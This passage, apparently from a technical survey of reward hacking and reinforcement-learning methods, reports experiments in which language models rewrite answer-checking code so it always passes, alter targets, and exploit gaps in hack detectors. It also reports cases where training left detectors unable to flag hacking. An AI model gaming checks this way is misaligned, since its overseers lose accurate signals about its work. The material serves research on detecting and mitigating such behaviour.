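The method also depends on the initial data. Without any, it hacked the reward as much as the ordinary algorithm did. For the four grid tasks, Opryshko and colleagues collected the data in versions with the loophole removed, which a designer could do only after finding the loophole. For the three continuous-control tasks (the arm, Ant and HalfCheetah), data from random movements was enough, because they seldom trigger the planted faults.

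In all seven tasks, the method came close to an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary algorithms hacked the written reward. A simpler method without screening trained a reward model on the same initial data, froze it and used its predictions in place of the written reward. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five tasks but failed badly in Absent Supervisor. It also failed in a task about watering tomatoes, but that comparison is unfair because the screening method had a model of the world that showed which tomatoes were really wet. Only Absent Supervisor therefore gives clear evidence that screening itself helps.

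The planted faults are also easy for the method to detect. In the modified HalfCheetah, a simulated sensor failure adds 1 point for every millimetre that the robot's front tip is below a reference height, provided the tip is low enough and the robot is moving at more than 6 metres per second. At 250 millimetres below, the bonus is 250 points per step, a large jump when the speed itself earns only about 6. A cheetah that slides on its back under the standard reward produces no such jump, because its reward at each step is still speed minus effort, as a good reward model would predict. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the circling boat in CoastRunners as an example. If the reward model has learned that the targets are worth points, the method will accept experience of circling.

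If the scores are always within $\epsilon$ of the true return, admitting a transition can make the resulting policy worse by at most $2\epsilon$, but nothing ensures that $\epsilon$ is small. In Absent Supervisor, increasing the number of supervisors on screen from 1 to 10 made the method less reliable, although the task had not changed.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried keeping the rejected transitions and replacing their rewards with a large punishment, but this worked less well than discarding them. Because the punished transitions stayed in memory, both copies learned to avoid the hack, and comparing the copies no longer showed where a new hacking transition would lead.

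### Penalties on detected hacks

Pan and colleagues suggested using a detector during training to penalise unwanted behaviour, but warned that this would also push the policy toward whatever the detector misses. Two 2026 studies tested such penalties on language models with the same puzzle and got very different results.

In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model receives some numbers and a target and has to write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once to reach the target. Given 44, 19 and 35 and a target of 98, it can add all three. The problem and the code that checks the answer are in separate files, and the model returns both. The written reward is 1 if the returned check passes, and the true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. The model can therefore earn the written reward by rewriting the check so that it always passes, or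 by changing the target.

Of eight models trained directly on this reward, only two learned to hack it. Khalifa and colleagues then trained models on 15,599 worked examples from a stronger model, which happened to cheat in about 1.2 percent of them. After reinforcement learning, one model that had not previously hacked the reward did so on more than 96 percent of puzzles.

To counter this, they subtracted a penalty $p$ from the reward for a hack:

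$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the check passes and the answer is right} \\ 1-p & \text{if the check passes but the answer is wrong} \\ 0 & \text{if the check fails} \end{cases}$$

The experiments tested penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Hacking fell below 20 percent, and the true reward recovered and kept improving. Larger penalties worked better, as the formula would suggest. With a penalty of $p$, a model that always attempts an honest answer earns more than one that always hacks only if it solves more than a fraction $1-p$ of the puzzles, which is 75 percent for the smallest penalty and 25 percent for the largest. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earns 0.25 on a puzzle the model can't solve, while an honest failure earns nothing.

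Instructions not to tamper with the check reduced hacking faster, but the stricter version also drove the true reward to zero. Removing the cheating examples before any training worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and the true reward reached about 0.78.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used the same puzzle and worked examples with a newer model. Their detector recognised only one kind of hack, in which the model replaces the check with one that always passes. When detected hacks were penalised, that kind disappeared. But on about 26 percent of attempts, the trained model deleted the part of the check that requires each number to be used exactly once, and the detector did not flag this. The result was similar for every penalty size tested. A developer who relied on the detector could have concluded that the model never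 hacked.

The results most likely differ because the detectors covered different hacks. Khalifa and colleagues' penalty applied to every hack, since it compared the written reward with the true one. They point out that a simple file comparison would also catch every hack, because each one in this puzzle requires changing the check or the problem. Such a comparison would also have caught the hack that Ward and colleagues' detector missed. Ward and colleagues left that gap on purpose to imitate real detectors, which make systematic errors.

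The other hacks available to the model also matter. Before reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues' model already removed the number rule in 1.6 percent of attempts and used the hack that the detector could see in 2.0 percent. Once the penalty made the detectable hack unrewarding, training could strengthen the other one. The two studies also used different models and training settings, so a direct test would train the same model with each detector.

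Another experiment suggests that the pattern of a detector's errors can matter more than their number. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, penalised hacks in a programming task. Simulated detectors that gave the wrong verdict at random 10 or 30 percent of the time worked as well as or better than realistic detectors that had been at least as accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for training to exploit, whereas a detector that always misses the same kind of hack leaves that hack fully rewarded.

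How training uses the detector may also matter. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), lowering the reward for detected hacks kept hacking near zero in all three runs. Adding the detector's output directly to the training loss worked at first, but most versions failed with longer training. By the end, none of the detectors used in the loss flagged the test examples of hacking at their original thresholds, even in runs where hacking remained rare.

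Ward and colleagues' own solution keeps the detector out of the reward. They add two sets of new neurons to the model. Training on attempts that the detector flags changes only one set, which the researchers delete after training, while most other attempts change both. On the puzzle, the hacking rate fell from 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning to 1.6 percent afterward, and the model solved more puzzles. In six simpler tasks, the method also reduced hacking more than penalties did, but the model often did worse on the intended task.

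### Planted and accidental faults

Experiments with planted faults can show what reduces or worsens reward hacking, but not how often it happens by accident. Ward and colleagues say they picked tasks and detectors for which penalties fail and did not measure how common such failures are in practice, so their 26 percent is not an estimate of how often penalties fail elsewhere. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that five of nine rewards were harmful, but this does not mean that most faulty rewards do harm.

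Researchers who plant a fault know where it is, so they can build a version of the task without it, write a detector for it and count every hack. Wong and colleagues warn that hacks outside such experiments are likely to be more varied and harder to describe. A method that requires the loophole to be known in advance may therefore look better in an experiment than on a new robot.

Khalifa and colleagues tried to make their experiment less artificial. They let the model edit its own tests because models in real training have been able to do so, and they took the cheating examples from a stronger model that cheated without being asked. These choices make the study a better guide to that kind of training, though it covers only open cheating within a single response.

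Experiments designed around deliberate faults can also reveal accidental ones. In Riverraid, some of Pan and colleagues' agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running. These agents earned a high written reward for staying alive without shooting.

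## Methods that reduce variance and what they do to the objective

Policy-gradient training estimates each update from a small batch of attempts, and the estimates vary so much between batches that a basic learner often fails to exploit even a loophole that yields a large reward. Engineers have added many methods to reduce this *variance* or limit the damage it does. Some don't change the average update, so the best policy under the written reward stays the same. Others change what training maximises, so a designer who adds one for stability may also be changing the reward.

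### Subtracting a baseline

In the step-or-fall example, falling earns 1.0 and stepping earns 0.3. At even odds, a sampled fall changes the preference for falling by 0.5 and a sampled step changes it by −0.15. The average, 0.175, is correct, but the two samples have opposite signs. Now suppose the learner first subtracts the average reward, 0.65:

$$(1.0-0.65)\times 0.5 = 0.175 \qquad (0.3-0.65)\times(-0.5) = 0.175$$

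Both samples now equal the exact gradient, and the noise is gone.

A baseline $b(s)$ never changes the average update, whatever its value. In any state, it contributes on average

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\sum_a\nabla\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The last step works because the action probabilities always add up to 1, so their changes cancel. The proof requires that the baseline $b$ not depend on the action. If the learner subtracted each action's own reward, for example, every update would be zero. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) state a general version in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, in which the baseline may depend on anything that happened before the action.

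The same proof applies to *reward-to-go*, which credits an action only with the rewards that follow it. Earlier rewards are already fixed when the policy picks the action, so dropping them amounts to subtracting a baseline. In one of Stanford's examples, a humanoid takes a large step back and then a small step forward. Its total reward is negative, so an update based on the full return makes both steps less likely. With reward-to-go, the forward step gets credit only for the forward motion.

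With a baseline, the falling robot learns to fall sooner and more reliably. Without one, a chance streak of steps could lower the preference for falling until the robot walked, even though the written reward favoured falling. If the baseline equals the current average reward, every sample raises the preference for falling, even when the sampled action is a step.

The average reward is not always the baseline that gives the lowest variance. Once the robot falls 90 percent of the time, its average reward is 0.93. Subtracting that gives samples of 0.007 for a fall and 0.567 for a step, which are further apart than the 0.1 and −0.27 produced with no baseline. A baseline of 0.37 would make both samples 0.063, the exact gradient. Keane and Gao (2022), in *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines*, derived the lowest-variance baseline for reinforcement learning in general and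 showed that it can be arbitrarily better than the usual baseline, but in most of their tests the usual baseline did about as well.

A baseline also can't add information that the reward lacks. Stanford's slides describe a robot that earns 1 for folding a jacket neatly, 0.5 for a wrinkled fold and 0 for anything else. Suppose one of four attempts produces a neat fold, while the others leave the jacket untouched, flatten it, or fold only the sleeves. After subtracting the average of 0.25, all three failures score −0.25, so training discourages folding the sleeves as much as doing nothing.

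### An imperfect baseline that still helps

The usual baseline is the *value function* $V(s)$, the expected return from state $s$ under the current policy. Subtracting it from $Q(s,a)$ gives the *advantage*, which is positive for actions better than the policy's average in that state. $V$ is not known exactly, so a second neural network learns to predict it.

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested how accurately PPO and TRPO estimate gradients when training simulated robots. Standard implementations estimate each gradient from about 2,000 state-action pairs. The paper compared these estimates with a reference gradient computed from ten million pairs. They matched poorly, and the match got worse on harder tasks and later in training. The correlation was sometimes zero or negative, even though the robots kept improving.

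The value network's predictions were also inaccurate, off by about 50 percent for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker. With 2,000 samples, using the network as a baseline reduced the variance of the gradient only slightly. Yet agents trained without a baseline ended up with almost ten times less reward. Ilyas and colleagues don't explain why such a small reduction in variance makes such a large difference, but their result shows that a method for reducing variance can determine which behaviour training finds without changing the objective.

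### Shortening the view ahead

Even with a good baseline, an estimate that adds up hundreds of future rewards is noisy. The learner can add up a few real rewards and let the value network predict the rest. The shortest version uses one reward:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

*Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) takes a weighted average of the one-step estimate, the two-step estimate and so on, which simplifies to

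$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel, leaving the real discounted return minus a baseline. At $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step estimate remains. With the common settings $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the term 50 steps ahead has a weight of about 5 percent, compared with 61 percent under $\gamma$ alone.

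A wrong value network can then reverse which action the update favours. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ and the robot nearly always steps, earning 0.3 each time, so standing is worth about 3.0, but the network predicts 0.5. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimated return from a step is $0.3 + 0.9\times 0.5 = 0.75$. A fall ends the episode and earns 1.0, so the update favours falling. At $\lambda = 1$, the estimate uses the real rewards, whose discounted sum is about 3.0, so the update favours stepping. A 50 percent error would not cause this reversal, because with a prediction of 1.5 the estimated return from a step is 1.65.

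Schulman and colleagues point out that each $\delta_t$ is the original reward plus potential-based shaping, with $V$ as the potential. The shaping terms cancel when summed with discount $\gamma$, so they don't change the ranking of policies. GAE sums them with the steeper discount $\gamma\lambda$, so they cancel only on average, and only if $V$ is correct. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance because more data reduces noise, while a biased learner can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

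Lowering $\gamma$ also reduces noise. If every reward carried independent noise of the same size, the variance of a long return would be proportional to $1/(1-\gamma^2)$, so going from 0.99 to 0.9 would reduce it almost tenfold. But the learner mostly ignores consequences more than about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps away, which is 10 steps at 0.9, compared with 100 at 0.99. If the designer cares about the undiscounted total, this introduces a bias no matter how accurate the value network is. In the version of the falling robot that can keep stepping, an engineer who lowered $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.5 to make the gradient less noisy would make falling the best policy without changing the reward code.

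### Scaling and clipping the reward

Large rewards produce large updates, so many implementations resize them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues describe the method in a widely used version of PPO from OpenAI, in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020). The code keeps a running discounted sum of rewards and divides each new reward by the standard deviation of that sum:

$$R_t = \gamma R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad r_t' = \frac{r_t}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

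Dividing every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. Reward scaling does this only approximately, because it divides by a standard deviation that drifts during training. Subtracting the mean as well can change which policy is best when episodes can end early, but the method doesn't do this. Scaling also changes the weight of the rewards relative to any term added afterwards. If the rewards shrink tenfold, a fixed bonus for randomness counts ten times as much relative to them.

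*Reward clipping* limits rewards to a range, usually −5 to 5 or −10 to 10, and can change which policy is best. Suppose a designer subtracts 100 for a fall, and a reckless gait earns 30 more than a careful one before it ends in a fall. The reckless gait then scores 70 less than the careful one. With clipping at −10, the fall subtracts only 10, and the reckless gait scores 20 more. The designer might miss this change because the reward function still shows the intended penalty and the clipping happens elsewhere in the code. If the code scales rewards by a running standard deviation before clipping them, whether the penalty is clipped also depends on that standard deviation, so the effective reward can change during training.

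Clipping can also weaken a faulty reward, but it may not weaken it enough. In the modified HalfCheetah with a broken sensor, ordinary running gave a reward of about 6 per step, and the fault could add 250. Clipping at 10 would remove most of that bonus, but the agent would still get more reward from triggering the fault than from running normally.

### A bonus for randomness

A policy that settles early on one action stops learning about the others. An *entropy bonus* counteracts this by adding a reward for unpredictability:

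$$J(\theta) + c\,\mathbb{E}\big[H(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s))\big], \qquad H = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The entropy $H$ is zero when the policy always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The coefficient $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

The bonus changes the best policy for as long as $c$ stays above zero. In the step-or-fall example, the best probability of falling becomes

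$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.7/c}}$$

With $c = 0.5$, the robot falls 80 percent of the time instead of 100 percent. It steps the rest of the time only because the bonus rewards variety. The bonus also works against the designer's repairs to the reward. If a fall earns 0 and a step earns 0.3 after the repair, a robot trained with $c = 0.1$ still falls about 5 percent of the time. Engineers can avoid this by reducing $c$ to zero late in training.

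Some algorithms go further and include entropy in the return. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which stores and reuses past experience, adds $\alpha H$ to the reward at every step, where $\alpha$ has the same role as $c$. The agent therefore gains by reaching situations in which it can act randomly later. With a finite set of actions, $H$ is never negative, so the term also acts as a small survival bonus. With continuous torques, $H$ becomes negative when the policy is precise enough, and the term then penalizes each further step.

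### Limiting each update

A gradient describes the return only near the current policy, so a large step can ruin a policy that was working. *Trust region* methods limit how far each update may go. TRPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\rho_t\,\hat A_t\right] \quad\text{with}\quad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

while keeping the average *KL divergence* between the old and new policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ, below a set limit. This takes a lot of computation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO as a simpler substitute, which maximises

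$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\right]$$

If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the old policy falls half the time, making a fall with a positive advantage more likely increases this objective only until the probability of falling reaches 60 percent. The minimum makes this limit one-sided, so if an update has made an action with a positive advantage less likely, raising its probability again still increases the objective.

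This limit does not change which policy is best, since no action has a positive advantage under an optimal policy. It also does not keep the policy near where it started. The ratio in each round is relative to the policy at the start of that round, so the policy can move by the full allowance again. If the probability of a fall begins at 1 percent and grows by the full 20 percent each round, it passes 95 percent after 25 rounds. A run of a million steps with 2,048 steps per round has 488 rounds.

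A penalty for diverging from a fixed reference policy does change the objective, and the change helps when the reward is wrong. Suppose training maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy under which the robot falls 1 percent of the time. The best policy's odds of falling are then the reference odds multiplied by $e^{0.7/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.35$, the robot falls about 7 percent of the time, however long training lasts. However, the penalty requires a reference policy that already behaves acceptably, and small changes to actions can still add up over an episode, as they did in Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose task.

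Both penalties use the same KL formula, so they are easy to confuse in code. Schulman and colleagues tested a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping, but they measured it from the previous policy, so it allows the same drift as clipping.

### Which parts do the work

An *ablation* removes or swaps one component of a method to measure its effect. Schulman and colleagues ran one in the 2017 PPO paper, using seven simulated robot tasks with three runs each. They rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because the score on the HalfCheetah task was far below that of a random policy.

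The researchers searched over the clipping range and the size of the penalty but kept the other settings fixed. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that much of PPO's success came from details in the code, such as reward scaling, the initial network weights and a learning rate that shrinks during training. They tuned the settings for each method and trained at least 80 agents for nearly every combination of task and method in the table below, which shows the average reward.

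| Method | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with code details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without them | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with details, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

On Hopper, a one-legged robot, adding the implementation details raised the reward by as much as 423, while switching algorithms changed it by at most 99. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that these details matter more than the choice between PPO and TRPO, and that PPO doesn't need clipping. Their results support the second claim less well than the first, because on Walker2d, PPO without clipping scored 425 less than standard PPO, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. The choice of algorithm also mattered on Humanoid, where TRPO with the details beat PPO by 224.

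Removing clipping ruined training in 2017 but not in 2020, and learning rates may explain the difference. After tuning, the versions without clipping used rates five to eight times smaller than standard PPO's, so the smaller steps probably did much of what clipping does to limit changes to the policy.

Clipping also limits the ratio only loosely. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as removing the incentive to push the ratio outside the range. The first step of each round starts at a ratio of 1, where clipping has no effect, so a large step can overshoot. Once a good action's ratio exceeds the limit, the gradient for that sample is zero and doesn't bring the ratio back down. Engstrom and colleagues found that the largest ratios on Humanoid regularly exceeded the limit, although the average KL divergence stayed small.

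In a separate test, they turned four code details on and off in all 16 combinations, with five runs each. Reward scaling, the weight initialization scheme and the shrinking learning rate were all necessary for the highest scores. Reward clipping was not among the four, so the test does not show whether it has any benefit that offsets its bias.

In the largest of these studies, *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated robots. They varied over 50 design choices in related groups, sampling settings at random because many choices interact, and compared the options by their near-best scores. PPO's objective did best on four robots and was among the best on the fifth. The plain policy gradient did worse on all five, probably because it doesn't correct for changes in the policy while the learner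 reuses the same data.

Some choices that seem minor had large effects. Making the last layer's initial weights smaller, so that the first actions centred on zero, improved the score on Humanoid by 66 percent. A $\lambda$ of 0.9 worked well everywhere. The discount factor $\gamma$ was one of the most important settings, and 0.99 was a reasonable starting value. Andrychowicz and colleagues treat $\gamma$ as part of the algorithm and score agents on the undiscounted return, so in their study a low $\gamma$ could not raise the score merely by making the task easier.

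Entropy bonuses and KL penalties brought no clear benefit, except on HalfCheetah. The researchers suggest that PPO's own limit on policy updates and the careful initialization of the policy made them redundant. One of the penalties used a fixed reference policy that drew random actions from a standard normal distribution. Staying close to this reference keeps a robot exploring but does not protect against a bad gait.

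### The same reward with a different learner

These studies scored agents by the reward supplied with each task. Ilyas and colleagues call it the "true reward" to distinguish it from the surrogate objective that PPO and TRPO maximize. They found that late in training, PPO's steps often raised the surrogate objective while lowering the task return, which is a failure to optimize the reward as written. With far more samples per update, TRPO's surrogate objective matched the return much more closely, but PPO's steps still lowered the return. None of the studies measured whether the agents moved as a designer would want.

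In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) tried to make SAC match PPO, the standard choice for training legged robots in thousands of parallel simulations. They cite a 2025 finding by Antonin Raffin that SAC fails there partly because the action range declared in the software is far too wide, which makes early exploration erratic. They took the range from each robot's joint limits instead, started with small random movements, added up five real rewards before relying on a prediction, and stopped treating time limits as falls.

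The last change corrects a bias, but its importance seems to depend on the setting. In 2020, Andrychowicz and colleagues found that handling time limits properly had no effect, probably because their episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps. Not everyone follows that study's other advice. The PPO settings that Sabatini and colleagues compared against leave the robot's observations unnormalised and clip the value network's updates, and the 2020 study recommended against both.

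One study compared SAC with PPO on seven robots on rough terrain, using the reward functions that engineers had written for PPO. SAC matched PPO on the four-legged robots and outperformed it on the humanoids, though it needed more computing time. SAC used a discount factor of 0.97 instead of PPO's 0.99. At 50 decisions per second, a fall two seconds away counted 5 percent as much as an immediate one for SAC and 37 percent as much for PPO, so the two algorithms were optimizing slightly different objectives.

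High final rewards did not always mean natural movement on the Unitree G1 humanoid, even though its reward already penalized bending the hips, arms, fingers and torso away from their default positions. Baselines, advantage estimates and step limits protect a run against noise and destructive updates, and by that standard this run had succeeded. Sabatini and colleagues suggest revisiting the reward.

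## Methods that restrict actions

A humanoid robot that is penalized slightly for bending its arms will still bend them whenever doing so increases its total reward. A limit is meant to prevent this however much reward the robot would gain. Some limits are built into the control code and apply from the first step of training. Others only influence learning, so a robot may break them many thousands of times before it learns to stay within them.

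### Limits in the control code

The simplest limit is a bounded action range, such as HalfCheetah's torque limits of −1 and 1. Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, suggest ending the policy network with a function like the hyperbolic tangent, whose output always stays in that range. If the policy chooses from a list of actions, the code can mask the forbidden ones by giving them zero probability. Both methods limit only what the policy commands, so a HalfCheetah with bounded torques can still land on its head.

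Many walking robots do not choose torques directly. The policy picks an offset from a default standing pose, and a faster conventional controller turns the offset into a torque at each joint:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^\star + \sigma a - q) - K_d\,\dot q$$

Here $a$ is the policy's output, $q^\star$ is the joint's default angle, $q$ is its current angle and $\dot q$ is its speed. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) uses this scheme on Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with $K_p = 4$ newton metres per radian and $\sigma = 0.5$. An output of zero tells the robot to stand, so an untrained policy's random outputs move the legs around a standing posture. However, the scheme doesn't cap the torque. Solo-12's motors should stay below 3 newton metres, but if an obstacle holds a joint 1 radian from its target, the controller applies 4 newton metres.

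A rate limit caps how fast a joint's commanded angle may change. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) set this limit at 5 radians per second for a humanoid's arms and 20 for its legs and waist, because the legs have to absorb shocks from uneven ground. At 50 decisions per second, those limits would allow changes of 0.1 and 0.4 radians per decision. Their robot learns to respect the limits during training. A designer could instead clip each change in code, which would always enforce the limits but would also block the sudden step that saves a robot from a fall.

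### Filters that correct an action

A *safety layer* sits between the policy and the motors. It predicts what an action will do and, if the prediction breaks a limit, substitutes the closest action that doesn't. With a linear prediction $c + g\cdot a$ and a limit $d$, the corrected action is

$$a' = a - \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{c + g\cdot a - d}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\right) g$$

Suppose a model predicts that a vehicle's next speed will be $0.8 + 0.5a$, where $a$ is the throttle, and the speed limit is 1. If the policy chooses full throttle, $a = 1$, the predicted speed is 1.3, so the safety layer reduces the throttle to 0.4, which brings the prediction down to 1. If the true coefficient is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the corrected action produces a speed of 1.08 and breaks the limit. Sometimes no action keeps the speed within the limit, for example when the vehicle is going too fast to slow down enough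 in one step.

In 2018, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed the *shield*, which accounts for consequences further ahead. The designer writes a rule, such as "always stay below cell 10", in a formal logic and supplies a model of how the robot moves. Software then works backward from the forbidden states to find every state from which a violation is unavoidable, and the shield blocks any action that leads to one.

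For example, a robot in a corridor must stay out of cell 10 and can change its speed by at most 1 before each move. At cell 7 with a speed of 2, it could keep its speed and move to cell 9. But from there it can slow only to 1, so its next move would take it into cell 10. Checking only the next position would allow the move to cell 9, while a shield makes the robot brake at cell 7.

*Control barrier functions* apply similar reasoning to continuous motion. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of the safe region, then allows only actions for which

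$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

The closer the robot is to a wall, the more slowly it may approach. If $h$ is the distance to the wall and the robot can set its speed directly, the rule limits its speed toward the wall to $\alpha h$. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, the limit is 2 metres per second at a distance of 2 metres and 0.1 metres per second at 10 centimetres, so the robot never reaches the wall. But if its sensor overestimates the distance by 10 centimetres, a robot that starts 2 metres away and always drives at the permitted speed touches the wall after about three seconds.

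Filters can protect real hardware during training if the model and sensors are good enough. They can also hide a bad policy. If the filter turns both full throttle and a throttle of 0.4 into 0.4, both actions earn the same reward, so training does not discourage full throttle. The policy may then be unsafe without the filter. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023) leaves such methods aside because its robots train in simulation, where a fall damages no hardware.

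### A penalty and a limit on the same speed

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps costs separate from the reward. The designer specifies one or more costs, such as energy use or contact between the body and the ground, and a limit $d_i$ for each. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{C_i}(\pi)\le d_i$$

where $J_{C_i}$ is the expected total of cost $i$, usually discounted in the same way as the return.

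A one-number example shows how this differs from a penalty. A robot earns reward equal to its speed $v$, and the designer wants $v^2$ to be at most 1. With a fixed penalty weight $w$, the robot maximises

$$v - w v^2$$

which is highest at $v = 1/(2w)$. A weight of 0.1 gives a speed of 5, so $v^2$ is 25 times the limit. Nothing in the formula says that 1 was the limit.

The Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. The weight, now known as a *Lagrange multiplier* and written $\lambda$, multiplies the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit:

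$$v - \lambda\,(v^2 - 1), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \beta\,(v^2-1)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the robot is too fast and falls while it is slower than necessary. It can only stop changing at $\lambda = 0.5$, where the best speed is 1. (The update printed in Huang, Zhang and colleagues' *ECO* (2026) has a minus sign in place of the plus, which would lower the multiplier when the robot breaks the limit. Their robot did meet its limit, so the error is probably only in the text.)

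A designer who already knew the answer could set a fixed penalty of 0.5 and get the same speed. But if the designer later doubled the reward for speed, the robot would speed up to 2 under the fixed penalty. The multiplier would instead rise to 1 and bring the speed back to 1.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

The step size $\beta$ is hard to choose. Suppose the robot starts with $\lambda = 0.1$ and a speed of 5, and learns the best speed for each new $\lambda$ before the next update. With $\beta = 0.01$, the first update raises $\lambda$ to 0.34 and the speed drops to about 1.5, which is still too fast. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first update raises $\lambda$ to 2.5 and the speed drops to 0.2, and the robot then needs 25 more updates to get back up to 0.9.

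In real training the policy also takes time to adapt, and the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising until it does. By the time the robot meets the limit, $\lambda$ is too high, so the robot slows too much, $\lambda$ falls too far, and the cycle repeats. In this example, if the speed follows its own gradient with learning rate $\alpha$, small errors oscillate whenever $\beta$ exceeds $\alpha/16$.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, attribute oscillation and overshoot to this delay. They also criticize the method for applying no penalty as a policy approaches its limit. That is true while the multiplier is still zero, but once it has risen, it continues to penalize the cost, as it does at a speed of 1 in the example.

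The available behaviours can also cause oscillation. Suppose a robot can run, for a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or walk, for a reward of 1 and no cost, and the average cost may not exceed 0.5. The best policy runs half the time. But running is better when $\lambda$ is below 1 and walking is better when it is above 1, so the learner may keep switching between them. The average cost over training then meets the limit, but the policy saved at the end may run all the time.

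### Other ways to enforce a limit

In 2017, Achiam, Held and colleagues published *Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO), which checks the limit before each update. It extends TRPO, and each update solves

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[A(s,a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_C(s,a)]\le d$$

together with TRPO's limit on how far the policy may change. $A_C$ is the cost version of the advantage, so the left side of the constraint predicts the new policy's cost from the current policy's data.

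The prediction is a straight-line approximation. In the speed example, the predicted cost for a robot at 0.8 is $0.64 + 1.6\,(v - 0.8)$. This reaches the limit of 1 at a speed of 1.025, where the true cost is 1.05. If each update may change the speed by at most 0.1, the robot goes to 0.9 and then 1.0 without breaking the limit. CPO therefore relies on small steps and usually comes close to the limit, but it does not guarantee meeting it exactly. Kim and colleagues, who wanted eleven constraints, also found that CPO's computing time grew in proportion to the number of constraints.

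Kim and colleagues instead used a *barrier*, which adds $\log(d - J_C)/t$ to the objective for each constraint. This term falls steeply as the cost nears its limit. In the speed example, the robot settles at about 0.90 with $t = 10$ and 0.99 with $t = 100$. In their robots, a small $t$ also left wide safety margins but lowered the task reward, while $t = 1000$ left one constraint broken and another at its limit. The logarithm is undefined when the cost exceeds its limit, so the method needs a policy that already meets its limits. An untrained robot doesn't meet them, so they started with looser limits and tightened them as it improved.

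A fixed penalty can also work if it applies only to the excess. With $v - \kappa\max(0, v^2-1)$, any $\kappa$ of at least 0.5 gives a speed of exactly 1. The weight must be at least as large as the final multiplier, but the designer doesn't know that value in advance. Ni and colleagues warn that too small a weight fails to enforce the limit and too large a weight makes training unstable.

They derive safe weights for one type of task. The robot earns $\alpha$ for reaching a goal, receives a penalty if it breaks a limit (which ends the episode) and loses some reward for the fuel or time it uses. If the penalty exceeds $\alpha$ and a policy that obeys the limits always loses less than $\alpha$ in total to fuel or time, the best policy reaches the goal safely. For a goal reward of 10 and a route of at most 20 steps, the deduction per step must be less than 0.5. The agent that left the room early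 lost 1 per step. The theorem assumes a system without noise and allows no extra reward for getting closer to the goal, so the reward is sparse. To get around this sparsity, Ni and colleagues first train on easier versions of the task.

### Limits on walking robots

Early tests of constrained algorithms used simulated benchmarks such as Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its robots must reach goals or press buttons while keeping contact with hazards within a set limit. Kim and colleagues note that CPO and the original barrier method had been tested only on benchmark tasks with one or two constraints.

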